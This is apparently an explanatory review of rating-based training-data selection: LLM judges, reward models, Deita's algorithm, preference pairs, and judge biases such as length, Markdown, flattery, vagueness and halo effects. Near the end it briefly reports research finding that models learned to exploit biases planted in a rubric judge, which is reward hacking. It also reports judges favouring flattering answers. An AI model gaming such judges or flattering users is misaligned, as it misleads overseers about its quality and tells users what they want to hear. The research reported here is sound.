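A scorer can also learn from human ratings. HelpSteer2's reward model is a large language model with an extra layer that outputs five numbers, one for each attribute, and training reduces the squared difference between these numbers and the human ratings. Because people rated each answer on a fixed scale, the model's scores are meant to be comparable across prompts, unlike those from a Bradley–Terry model. Wang and colleagues also argue that predicting verbosity separately helps the model avoid confusing length with quality.

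### How noisy are the ratings?

Noise, unlike bias, has no consistent direction. It gives equally good answers different scores. For example, Pang and colleagues print three answers to requests for three applications of artificial intelligence. GPT-4o mini scored the answers 4, 3 and 1, although those that got 4 and 1 name the same applications: language processing, facial recognition and self-driving cars.

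DS2 is a method for estimating how often ratings are wrong when no true scores are known. It assumes that an example and its two closest neighbours in meaning deserve the same score, so if their ratings differ, at least one must be wrong. In a simplified case with only "good" and "bad" ratings and an error rate *e* for both, the ratings of two neighbours differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If 32% of pairs differ, the error rate is 20%, assuming the judge is right more often than not.

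The full method uses groups of three and all six scores. For each judge, it produces a matrix of probabilities, such as the chance that an example whose true score is 4 is rated 3. GPT-4o mini's errors are mostly between adjacent scores, while Llama and Mistral make more errors and vary more. The table shows the average gap between an example's rating and those of its two neighbours, before and after correction.

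| Judge | Gap of 1 point or less: before | After | Gap above 2 points: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81.0% | 82.5% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 80.5% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 78.8% | 11.5% | 4.1% |

Pang and colleagues use the matrix to estimate how many examples with each score are rated wrongly. They then pick out the examples whose scores agree least with their neighbours' and replace those scores with ones based on the neighbours' scores. Because this method works by making neighbours agree, the smaller gaps after correction don't show that the ratings are more accurate.

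Training models on the selected data gives better evidence. Pang and colleagues chose 10,000 examples by either raw or corrected scores, using three judges and three base models. Correction raised average benchmark results in eight of the nine combinations of judge and base model and made no difference in the ninth. The gains were at most 1.9 points and often 0.5 or less, so correction probably helps a little.

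The method depends on neighbours deserving the same score, which isn't always true. "15% of 500 is 75" and "15% of 500 is 85" are almost identical texts, but only one is correct. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their ratings also cover rarity and informativeness, and that a few bad groups have little effect on the average. That may be acceptable for the overall estimate, but the method can still lower the score of an individual correct answer.

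DS2 also assumes that a judge's errors on neighbouring examples are independent. If the judge treats a common myth as true, it will probably overrate every answer that repeats it, and neighbouring examples will share the wrong score. Top ratings are rare, so correction tends to move them towards the most common score, usually 3. Pang and colleagues therefore limit how many scores can change.

Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, found instability in a score that involves no judge's opinion. Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) measures how much an instruction helps a model predict the answer:

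IFD = perplexity of the answer given the instruction / perplexity of the answer alone

Developers who use the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score prefer high scores below 1, because they expect a model to learn more from answers that are hard to predict even with the instruction. Fu and colleagues replaced "average" with "mean" in an instruction asking for the average of four integers. The score fell sharply, although the task was the same. A developer with a fixed cut-off might therefore keep one version and discard the other.

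This single example doesn't show that LLM judges are equally sensitive to wording, but Fu and colleagues' remedy is more general. They add small random changes to the numerical representation of each example, score it repeatedly, and prefer examples whose scores stay high and vary little. With GPT-2, a small, old model, a refined version of this method takes about 40 minutes for 52,000 examples on one GPU. Developers could similarly have a judge score several paraphrases of each example, but each extra scoring would cost more money.

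### People and models as raters

The quality of human ratings depends on the raters and the rating process. When Liu and colleagues tried recruiting raters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the raters' answers were inconsistent and many struggled to follow the instructions. They used four fellow researchers instead, and agreement was 77% in a check on 50 pairs. The HelpSteer2 raters also began with only moderate agreement, despite having a detailed guide.

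People don't fully agree even on narrow questions. In *RLBFF*, three volunteers checked whether yes-or-no judgments extracted from written feedback matched that feedback. At least two of the three endorsed the judgment in 88.9% of cases, but their agreement with one another was only 0.447 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The two figures are compatible because kappa can be low when nearly every case gets the same verdict.

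In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-4's ratings limit the quality of datasets such as UltraFeedback. GPT-4 picks the right answer 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a test for reward models, while the best reward models exceed 95%. But they point out that GPT-4 helped determine some of RewardBench's correct answers and that formatting gives some of them away, so the test is poorly suited to comparing human and model judgments.

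Judges have also improved a lot since GPT-4. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders on medical and science rubrics. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which accounts for both missed and mistaken verdicts and weights "met" and "not met" equally. These scores are within the range of agreement between human graders on two comparable benchmarks. For specific criteria like these, a strong 2026 model seems to substitute for a human grader about as well as another human would. The result may not carry over to depth or creativity, which are much vaguer criteria.

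Human raters still have some practical advantages over models. The HelpSteer3 raters could search the internet to check claims, and those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree. In 2025, Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well a model acting as a specialist compares with a real specialist.

Raters can also explain their choices, although their explanations may be incomplete. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), 90.1% of written justifications mention qualities close to the HelpSteer attributes, 5.9% mention style, and 1.4% mention things like agreement with the user. The guidelines told raters to focus on substance, so they had good reason not to mention style even when it influenced them.

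Developers can use one kind of rater to check the other. Lee and colleagues compare the preferences recorded in a dataset with a model's scores and flag the examples where the two disagree most. Reviewers can then reread those examples first, though the disagreement doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

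## How do ratings decide which examples a model is trained on?

The simplest way to choose training examples by rating is to keep those that reach a cut-off. In *AlpaGasus* (2023), ChatGPT scored each of the 52,000 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5 on one criterion, such as accuracy, and the researchers kept the roughly 9,000 that reached 4.5. When ChatGPT rated helpfulness instead, they trained on only about 2,000.

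Another simple rule is top *k*, which means ranking the pool and taking the first *k* examples. This fixes the size of the training set and lets the minimum score vary, while a cut-off fixes the minimum score and lets the size vary. If a new version of the judge adds half a point to every score, a cut-off of 4.5 admits every example that used to get a 4, but top *k* still picks the same examples.

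With either rule, the developer has to guess how much data to keep. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked answers by score and trained Llama 2 7B Chat on the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on. Results rose, fell, then rose again as the share grew. A developer who stopped at the first drop could miss a larger set that works better.

Both rules also treat each example separately, so they can fill a training set with near-copies or with one kind of answer. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, try two remedies. They don't use quality ratings. Their score measures how much a model's predictions for an example change after brief training on a small sample of the target task. But their remedies would work with ratings too:

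- They take half the training set from the top scorers and the other half at random, which adds variety.
- Because their score favours short examples, they divide the pool into ten equally large groups by length and take the same number of top scorers from each.

A developer whose judge favours long answers could use the same grouping, but it would select short answers even where the long ones really are better.

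### Deita's algorithm

Liu and colleagues combine two ratings and add a check for near-duplicates:

1. They multiply each example's quality score by its complexity score.
2. They sort the pool by this product, highest first.
3. They take the next example on the list and find the most similar one among those already chosen. To compare two examples, they convert each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and measure the cosine similarity of the two lists. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction.
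4. If the similarity is below 0.9, they add the example to the training set. Otherwise they skip it.
5. They stop when the set reaches the planned size, such as 6,000.

Here is how this works on six invented examples when there is room for three. Both scores run from 1 to 6. Examples A and B have a similarity of 0.95, and no other pair has a similarity above 0.7.

| Example | Quality | Complexity | Product | Result |
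|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Plan a week of vegetarian meals | 5 | 5 | 25 | Chosen |
| B. Plan a week of vegan meals | 4 | 6 | 24 | Skipped |
| C. Find the bug in a sorting program | 5 | 4 | 20 | Chosen |
| D. Explain how two contract clauses conflict | 3 | 6 | 18 | Chosen |
| E. Explain vaccines to a child | 4 | 4 | 16 | Not reached |
| F. Name the capital of France | 6 | 1 | 6 | Not reached |

A goes in first because there is nothing to compare it with. B is left out because it is too similar to A, but C and D are different enough to fill the remaining places.

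D has the worst answer of the six, but its complexity score places it above E, which has decent scores for both quality and complexity. F has a perfect answer, "Paris", but ranks last. Ranking by quality alone would have chosen F, A and C, while requiring at least 4 on both scores would have kept A, B, C and E. Ranking by the product of the two scores therefore selects some hard questions with weak answers, and the model is trained on those answers.

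Short answers can score low even when they are good. The README for Deita's released code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Deita* page, includes a request for a word to describe a user interface with helpful tooltips. The answer, "User-friendly or intuitive UI", seems fine, but the quality scorer gives it 2.02. Multiplying that by the maximum complexity score of 6 would give only about 12, so the example would still rank below E.

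Long conversations have an advantage because Liu and colleagues multiply each turn's quality and complexity scores, then add up the results for all the turns. Ten turns that each get 2 for quality and 2 for complexity total 40, while a single exchange with perfect scores of 6 gets only 36. This could affect much of the selection, because two collections of conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat, supply 163,000 of the 306,000 examples in the pool. Averaging the turns' scores would remove the advantage.

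### Is the filter a distance or a similarity?

Liu and colleagues call the measure in the filter a cosine *distance*, and their rule keeps an example if this distance to its nearest chosen neighbour is below 0.9. That can't be right if "distance" has its usual meaning. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) gives the standard definition:

cosine distance = 1 − cosine similarity

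If the rule used a true distance, it would accept an exact copy of an example already chosen and reject one unlike anything in the set, because identical embeddings have a distance of 0. In the worked example, it would accept B, with a distance of 0.05.

The rule only makes sense if 0.9 is a similarity cut-off. The released code's README gives 0.9 as the default threshold and "cosine" as the metric, which fits this reading but doesn't prove it. Argilla's *EmbeddingDedup*, a separate deduplication tool, describes a 0.9 threshold the same way, with any pair above that cosine similarity counted as a duplicate.

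The confusion affects Argilla's *DeitaFiltering*, an open-source version of the algorithm. It computes a true distance and correctly reverses the comparison, keeping examples whose distance is at least the threshold, but the default threshold is still 0.9. A distance of 0.9 is a similarity of 0.1, so the tool rejects any example that even slightly resembles another. Argilla's tutorial on the method sets the threshold to 0.04 instead, equivalent to a similarity of 0.96.

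Argilla's version also compares each example with the whole pool, not just with those already chosen, so two near-duplicates eliminate each other. In an example from its documentation, the tool is set to select the best of three rows, whose products are 0.25, 0.36 and 0.49. It returns the row with 0.25 because the other two resemble each other. Liu and colleagues' procedure would have returned the row with 0.49, since it always selects the top example first. In the meal-plan example, a distance threshold of 0.1 would remove both A and B and leave C, D and E.

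The right threshold also depends on the embeddings. Liu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.8 to 0.9. Results held up across this range with embeddings from LLaMA 13B, the model they were about to train, but fell sharply at some settings with E5-Large-V2, a model made specifically for embeddings. A developer who switches embedding models can't assume that a threshold of 0.9 will still identify examples that are nearly the same.

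Liu and colleagues also tested a filter that doesn't need a similarity threshold. A model tags each example by topic and purpose, and the filter keeps an example only if it has a tag that the set lacks. If the model tagged B as vegan food, B would now pass. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the developer thinks the trained model would learn anything new from a second meal plan.

### From ratings to preference pairs

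Ratings can also produce data for preference training, which needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The usual method is to collect several answers from different models, rate them, and pair a high-rated answer with a low-rated one. For example, if four answers get 4.5, 4, 3 and 1.5, pairing the best with the worst gives a gap of 3 points.

For Tülu 3 (2024), the research institute Ai2 used a variation on this method, in which GPT-4o rated four answers to each prompt on the same four criteria as UltraFeedback. Ai2 averaged each answer's four ratings, took the answer with the highest average as the preferred one, and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

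With pairs, nobody has to compare a poem with a tax answer, as they might when ranking a whole pool. The developer still has to decide which prompts to use and how far apart in quality the two answers should be. The judge is least likely to get the order wrong when the best answer is paired with the worst. But the worst answer might be a refusal or be in the wrong language, and a model that already avoids those mistakes would learn little from the pair.

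The mathematics of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs, gives one reason to expect this. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and weights each pair as follows:

weight = logistic(−margin)

The margin measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did before DPO began. It starts at 0, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Once the margin reaches 3, the weight is below 0.05. If the model quickly learns an obvious difference between two answers, that pair soon contributes little to training. The margin depends on the model being trained, and the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers is only a rough guide to it.

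Lee and colleagues argue that developers should look for small gaps between good answers. For each prompt, their *Alignment Data Map* records the mean and variance of the answers' scores. With two answers, the variance is the square of half the gap:

| Scores of the two answers | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 8.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 and 2 | 5.5 | 12.25 |

Only the first row gives the model a good answer to imitate, but choosing by gap alone can't separate it from the second. Lee and colleagues therefore set aside the third of prompts with the highest variance, then split the rest into high-mean and low-mean groups.

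They tested each third on UltraFeedback, with DPO and with SimPO, a related method. The table shows the AlpacaEval win rates for Llama 3 8B.

| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 3.95% | 3.95% |
| Random third | 13.47% | 4.90% |
| Large gaps | 8.59% | 4.23% |
| Small gaps, poor answers | 11.55% | 5.17% |
| Small gaps, good answers | 17.73% | 25.24% |
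| Full dataset | 18.19% | 17.54% |

Training on good answers with small gaps between them worked much better than training on answers with large gaps. But poor answers with small gaps worked about as well as a random third of the data, or slightly worse, so the quality of the answers seems to matter at least as much as the size of the gap.

The result is also less consistent than this table suggests. With Mistral 7B and DPO, good answers with small gaps gave the lowest win rate of any training set, although all the win rates fell between 6.65% and 7.20%. On a second dataset, with human preferences, the win rates ranged only from 4.17% to 4.98%. "Good" in these tests meant close to a reference answer written by GPT-4o, which might give the third with good answers and small gaps an advantage with a GPT-4-based judge. Lee and colleagues repeated the SimPO test on Llama with two other scoring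 methods. Good answers with small gaps still did well ahead of the other thirds, with a win rate of 27.59% using a reward model's scores and 16.28% using GPT-4's ratings.

*R.I.P* starts from the prompts and reaches a similar rule. It assumes that bad prompts, such as unclear ones, produce poor answers that vary widely in quality. It therefore filters prompts by the quality of the rejected answer and the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers, and reports large gains on several benchmarks.

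There are two reasons not to take this too far. First, a judge can easily put two close answers in the wrong order. Pang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o mini's errors are mostly between adjacent scores, where the gap is small. Second, some distinctions may be too fine for the model to learn. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* found that overly difficult preference examples made results worse for four models on two datasets, and that how much difficulty a model could handle depended on its capacity. A pair of nearly equal answers is quite likely to be difficult, though a small gap and difficulty aren't the same thing.

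For Olmo 3 (2025), Ai2 instead built many of its pairs by taking the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. This makes it fairly safe to assume that the preferred answer is better without rating each one, and the gap in quality is usually wide. Developers haven't settled on an ideal gap, which probably depends on the model and the training method.

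### Quality ratings in published training recipes

Meta used similar selection rules for Llama 3, according to its 2024 report. The company counted an example as high quality if a reward model scored it in the top quarter or if Llama 3 itself gave it full marks. Llama rated general English text on accuracy, instruction-following and tone. It rated code on whether it had bugs and whether the answer matched what the user wanted. The two methods often gave different results, and accepting examples that passed either one captured more of the good data. Since the top quarter always passed, this step removed at most three-quarters of the examples.

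Meta then grouped similar conversations, sorted each group by quality multiplied by difficulty, and skipped any that were too similar to those already kept. This is nearly the same as Deita's procedure, except that Meta explicitly used a similarity measure for the comparison.

*LegalOne* (2026), a family of models for legal reasoning, uses a much stricter rule and drops any example that gets a score below 7 out of 10 on any criterion. Simple filters first remove duplicates, truncated answers, and text that mixes too much Chinese and English. A judge model then scores each remaining example on several qualities, including whether the reasoning is logical, complete and legally sound, and gives an overall score for how well the example would teach legal reasoning.

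With this rule, a high score can't make up for a low one, so an example like D would fail. But each extra criterion adds another chance of losing a good example to a rating error. If an example had a 90% chance of passing each of five independent checks, it would pass all five only 59% of the time. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so the loss would normally be smaller.

*FineInstructions* (2026) gives a single rating to each pair of instruction and answer made from pretraining documents. The judge is Flow Judge, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, and only pairs that score at least 4 out of 5 are kept. The top grade goes to an answer that addresses the question without irrelevant, vague or repetitive content, so a judge following this scale should mark down padding like the praise in the book example. In practice, the judge also removes pairs with garbled instructions or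 answers that the source document doesn't support.

Some developers have the judge check answers against a source. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) used a model to write questions and answers about German laws at four levels of difficulty. A reviewer model then checked each pair against only the text of the relevant law. It could discard invalid or low-quality pairs but couldn't add or rewrite any, so variety came from the difficulty levels and the reviewer only removed mistakes. The legal text also gives a judge a firmer basis for its verdict than it would have when rating an answer's depth.

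Quality filtering was still part of fully open training recipes in September 2026. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), filtering cut the fine-tuning pool for a 7-billion-parameter model almost in half, and the model's average score on six benchmarks rose by about one point.

The share of data that developers discard varies enormously:

| Recipe | Year | Examples in pool | Examples kept | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
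| *AlpaGasus* | 2023 | 52,000 | about 9,000 | 83% |
| Deita | 2023 | 306,000 | 6,000 | 98% |
| *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* | 2026 | 31,777 | 23,905 | 25% |
| *ZGCM-1* | 2026 | about 2,080,000 | 1,145,000 | 45% |

The two 2026 recipes drop much less, but four cases are too few to show a trend, and the recipes had different aims. *AlpaGasus* and Deita partly tested how little data a model needs, so their researchers had a reason to cut as much as possible. The German law reviewer only had to remove bad examples from a set made for one purpose. A judge mostly has to recognise bad answers to remove the worst 25%, but to find the best 2% it has to distinguish between answers that may all be good.

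## What do the ratings reward besides quality?

When most of the answers in a pool are acceptable, even a judge's mild preference for lists or long answers could determine which ones are kept. Ratings alone can't reveal such a preference, because longer answers may score higher either because the judge favours length or because they are better. Researchers therefore build pairs of answers that differ, as far as possible, in only one property.

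*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, flattery, jargon and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to have more of the property, then rewrote the result to have less. The study compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people chose between the two versions, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Four reward models and three LLM judges also chose between them.

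Averaged over the five properties, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for random choice. But human judgments are an unreliable standard for some of these properties. The paper's agreement figures imply that all three people agreed on only about 14 of 89 length pairs and 19 of 85 flattery pairs, fewer than expected by chance.

### Length

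People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of the length pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1%. GPT-4o wrote the longer versions from a prompt to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, so most of the extra words were padding. In one example, it turned a plain sentence about exercise into a long one about "cardiovascular system functionality", so some people may have objected more to the stilted wording than to the length.

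Favouring longer answers isn't always a mistake, because a full answer to a hard question needs more words. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether judges reward completeness or just length, using two sets of answer pairs. The first set paired each of 50 answers with a version about 2.8 times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. The second paired each of 25 thorough answers with a version cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that rewards completeness should prefer the longer answer only in the second set, while a judge that just rewards length should prefer it in both.

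All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of pairs in the second set, but they differed on the padded answers. The table shows the share of verdicts for the padded answer minus the share for the concise one. A judge that chose the padded answer 60% of the time, the concise one 20%, and a tie 20% would get +0.40. The last column gives the same measure for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text.

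| Judge | Padded over concise | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The defence therefore works only partly for Llama and the two Gemini models, which detect incomplete answers but also reward padding. The slightly negative scores for GPT-4o and Claude could be due to chance, since there were only 50 pairs.

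These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and other 2026 work found much less length bias. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, cite an audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments in which verbosity bias stayed below 0.011. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between answer length and score was at most 0.15. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specialised models, but the extra length didn't earn them higher scores. A developer has to test a judge to know whether it favours length.

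Human raters also vary in how much they favor longer answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowd workers preferred longer answers until they became repetitive. In HelpSteer2, where raters had detailed guidance, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between an answer's length and its helpfulness rating.

Some apparent length bias may really be a preference for answers that contain more information, whether or not that information is correct. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested for this preference in models that judge answers about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. Always picking the more informative answer, without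 looking at the image, would give accuracies of 68% and 50%, close to the judges' actual results.

### Formatting and style

Four of the five judges in Soumik's test preferred Markdown more strongly than they preferred anything about padding, although both versions had the same content. Markdown might be easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, close to GPT-4o's 53%, while the other four judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. A sample this small gives only a rough idea of what people want, but the gap between the people and most of the judges is wide.

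Bharadwaj and colleagues' results reflect better on the reward models, which chose the list version of an answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. The questions were single sentences from Chatbot Arena, and many may have suited a list. The reward models could also have learned this preference from people. In a sample of their training data, human raters chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was a list.

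In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared how much bad style and wrong answers lower a model's score. They took one model's answers to a set of difficult prompts, changed all the answers in the same way, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The table shows how much of its original score the model lost.

| Change to every answer | Score lost |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
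| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The changes differ in size, since one wrong fact leaves most of an answer intact while sarcasm affects every sentence. But the order is worrying for choosing training data, because a developer who ranked examples with this judge would be much more likely to discard a terse, correct answer than a polished one with a serious error.

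### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested whether confident wording hides errors from people. Five models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions, under hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language. Three separate groups of crowd workers assessed the 1,500 answers. One group rated overall quality, another marked errors, and the third rated assertiveness and complexity.

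The instructions could also change how many errors the models actually made, so the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as factually wrong.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
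| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The assertive answers had about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, but the crowd workers reported fewer than a third as many. They reported about one error for every eleven that the researchers found in assertive answers, compared with more than one for every two in cautious answers. Their instructions told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but many probably skipped this because they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked.

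The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own checks aren't strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. This would explain why the cautious answers contained fewer errors, but not why crowd workers noticed a larger share of those errors.

Assertive answers also got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. Good answers may come across as more confident, so this doesn't show that confidence caused the higher ratings. In an earlier part of the study, with 900 answers and no instructions about tone, the researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the user's request had much less effect, so a model could get high ratings while making many of these mistakes.

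LLM judges can also fail to notice when a claim has been broadened or strengthened. Chen and colleagues had seven judges decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, before and after the claims were edited. Some edits broadened a claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins, and others strengthened it, for instance by deleting "may". The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits that left the meaning alone, but changed it after only 31.9% of those that changed the meaning. They missed strengthened claims more often than broadened ones, by about 12 percentage points, and all seven judges showed this difference. If judges of training data behave the same way, a model could learn to drop justified doubts from its answers without being scored lower.

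### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

For the flattery pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions with an opinion built in, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. One answer in each pair validated the user's view, and the other didn't. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, LLM judges about 75% to 85% of the time, and reward models less often than people did. The exact size of the gap between people and models is uncertain because the three people agreed so little with one another on these pairs.

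The reward models and people differed more clearly on jargon. The models preferred the more technical version in 47.5% of pairs, close to an even split, while people preferred it in only 20.9%.

The vague versions mention many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them. For a question about how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions, the specific answer discusses particular models and how to train them on ambiguous dialogues, while the vague one has headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges" with little under them. People preferred the specific answer, but a reward model scored the vague one higher. The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people preferred it. The three people who judged vagueness were the researchers themselves, because the questions required expertise. They agreed with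 one another much more often than the crowd workers who judged length did.

Vagueness is a particular problem for a criterion like depth. A list of ten topics can look more thorough than a good explanation of one, and a judge that counts topics will rate the list higher even if the developer wanted the explanation.

### A judge's preference for its own text

Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023 but had too little data to call it a bias. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude v1 gave its own about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own answers.

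Self-preference is harder to isolate than length or formatting because two models' answers differ in many ways. If Gemini rates its own answer higher, that answer may simply be better. Soumik compared answers from Gemini and Claude and found that judges didn't consistently favour their own model family. He also cites a 2026 finding that a judge's capability has little relationship to how strongly it favours itself, so developers can't count on a stronger judge to solve the problem.

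A model's preference for its own phrasing could matter a lot, because models write much of the data that other models then rate. For example, ChatGPT wrote, rewrote and scored answers for Deita's quality scorer. If ChatGPT favoured its own phrasing, each rewrite could have raised the score just by replacing someone else's style with ChatGPT's.

### Are separate scores really separate?

Raters who score each quality separately may still let one overall impression influence every score. Psychologists have studied this halo effect since 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes a common definition, "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes".

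Hosking and colleagues demonstrated this halo effect by showing crowd workers answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Such answers should score lower for relevance but not for factual accuracy, which the workers were told to judge regardless of the request. The workers still marked these answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. They didn't penalise them for repetition or formatting, so the halo effect applied to only some qualities.

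LLM judges make similar mistakes. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Most of its scores correlated more closely with one another than human experts' scores did. Its score for one quality sometimes matched the experts' score for a different quality better than their score for the same one. The researchers then wrote precise definitions and damaged texts in 18 ways, such as misspelling words or deleting a sentence, each meant to harm a particular quality. Even GPT-4 still confused the qualities, so vague definitions can't be the whole explanation.

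Feuer and colleagues asked four judges for an overall preference and for separate verdicts on five criteria. The table shows how closely the verdicts on each criterion matched the overall preference.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations are between models' total scores, and they are higher partly because strong models tend to be better at several things at once. But a correlation of 0.999 means that the style score added almost no information beyond the overall score. In HelpSteer2, by contrast, it was correctness that nearly matched the raters' helpfulness score.

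A high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, because good qualities often go together. A student who argues well probably also writes grammatically. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to account for this with 12 judges and 2,377 school essays. He used a statistical model to estimate the scores expected from each essay's quality and each judge's strictness, then measured whether the differences between actual and expected scores were still correlated across criteria.

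By this measure, the judges weren't clearly worse than trained people. On one set of English essays, their leftover correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The judges had looked worse in Sunkavalli's original comparison, which used different essays for people and models, so he considers the question open.

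He also reduced the leftover correlation by having six cheaper judges score each criterion in a separate request. The median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has judges assess one criterion at a time for the same reason. This method takes more requests, six per answer for the MT-Bench list, and it can't help if the judge misunderstands what depth is.

### What length control does

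The length-controlled win rate from Dubois and colleagues estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose a judge's verdicts follow a simplified version of their formula:

probability of a win = logistic(quality + length bonus)

The bonus is 1 when an answer is much longer than the baseline's and 0 when the two are equally long. Model A has a quality of 0 and writes long answers 80% of the time. Model B has a quality of 0.5 and writes them 20% of the time.

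| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins when its answer is much longer | 73% | 82% |
| Wins when lengths are equal | 50% | 62% |
| Raw win rate | 68% | 66% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 50% | 62% |

Model A leads on the raw win rate only because it writes long answers so often. Each model's answers vary in length, so the regression can estimate how much its chance of winning rises with length. Setting this length bonus to 0 puts model B ahead.

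The correction doesn't account for why long answers win, though. If model A's long answers won because they included every step of a recipe, the regression would still treat the extra wins as length bias, and 50% would be too low. When a model's answers are always long, there are no equal-length comparisons, so the formula has to extrapolate. The correction removes a preference for Markdown only where formatting and length go together.

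A length-controlled win rate also describes a whole model, while a developer selecting data needs a score for each example. The developer could run a similar regression on the ratings in a pool and subtract the part of each rating that length predicts, but this would penalise complete answers along with padded ones. Soumik's padded and truncated pairs make it possible to distinguish these two cases, but only because he knew how each answer had been altered.

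Controlling for length can create the opposite bias, toward shorter answers. Chen and colleagues found this in RewardBench, whose developers had required correct answers to be no longer than wrong ones. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs.

### Other corrections

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to train the biases out of their reward models. They took pairs from the existing training data in which neither answer showed a given bias, then had GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected answer. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per bias, sometimes with extra examples from Chatbot Arena, were enough to change the models' preferences. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

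Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by about 23 and 17 percentage points. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points, which could be chance. For lists and flattery, it rose slightly, probably because the reward models hadn't favoured either more than people did. This kind of training works best against a bias that someone has already measured. Even a small remaining bias may matter in reinforcement learning. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that models learned to exploit most of the biases deliberately added to a judge.

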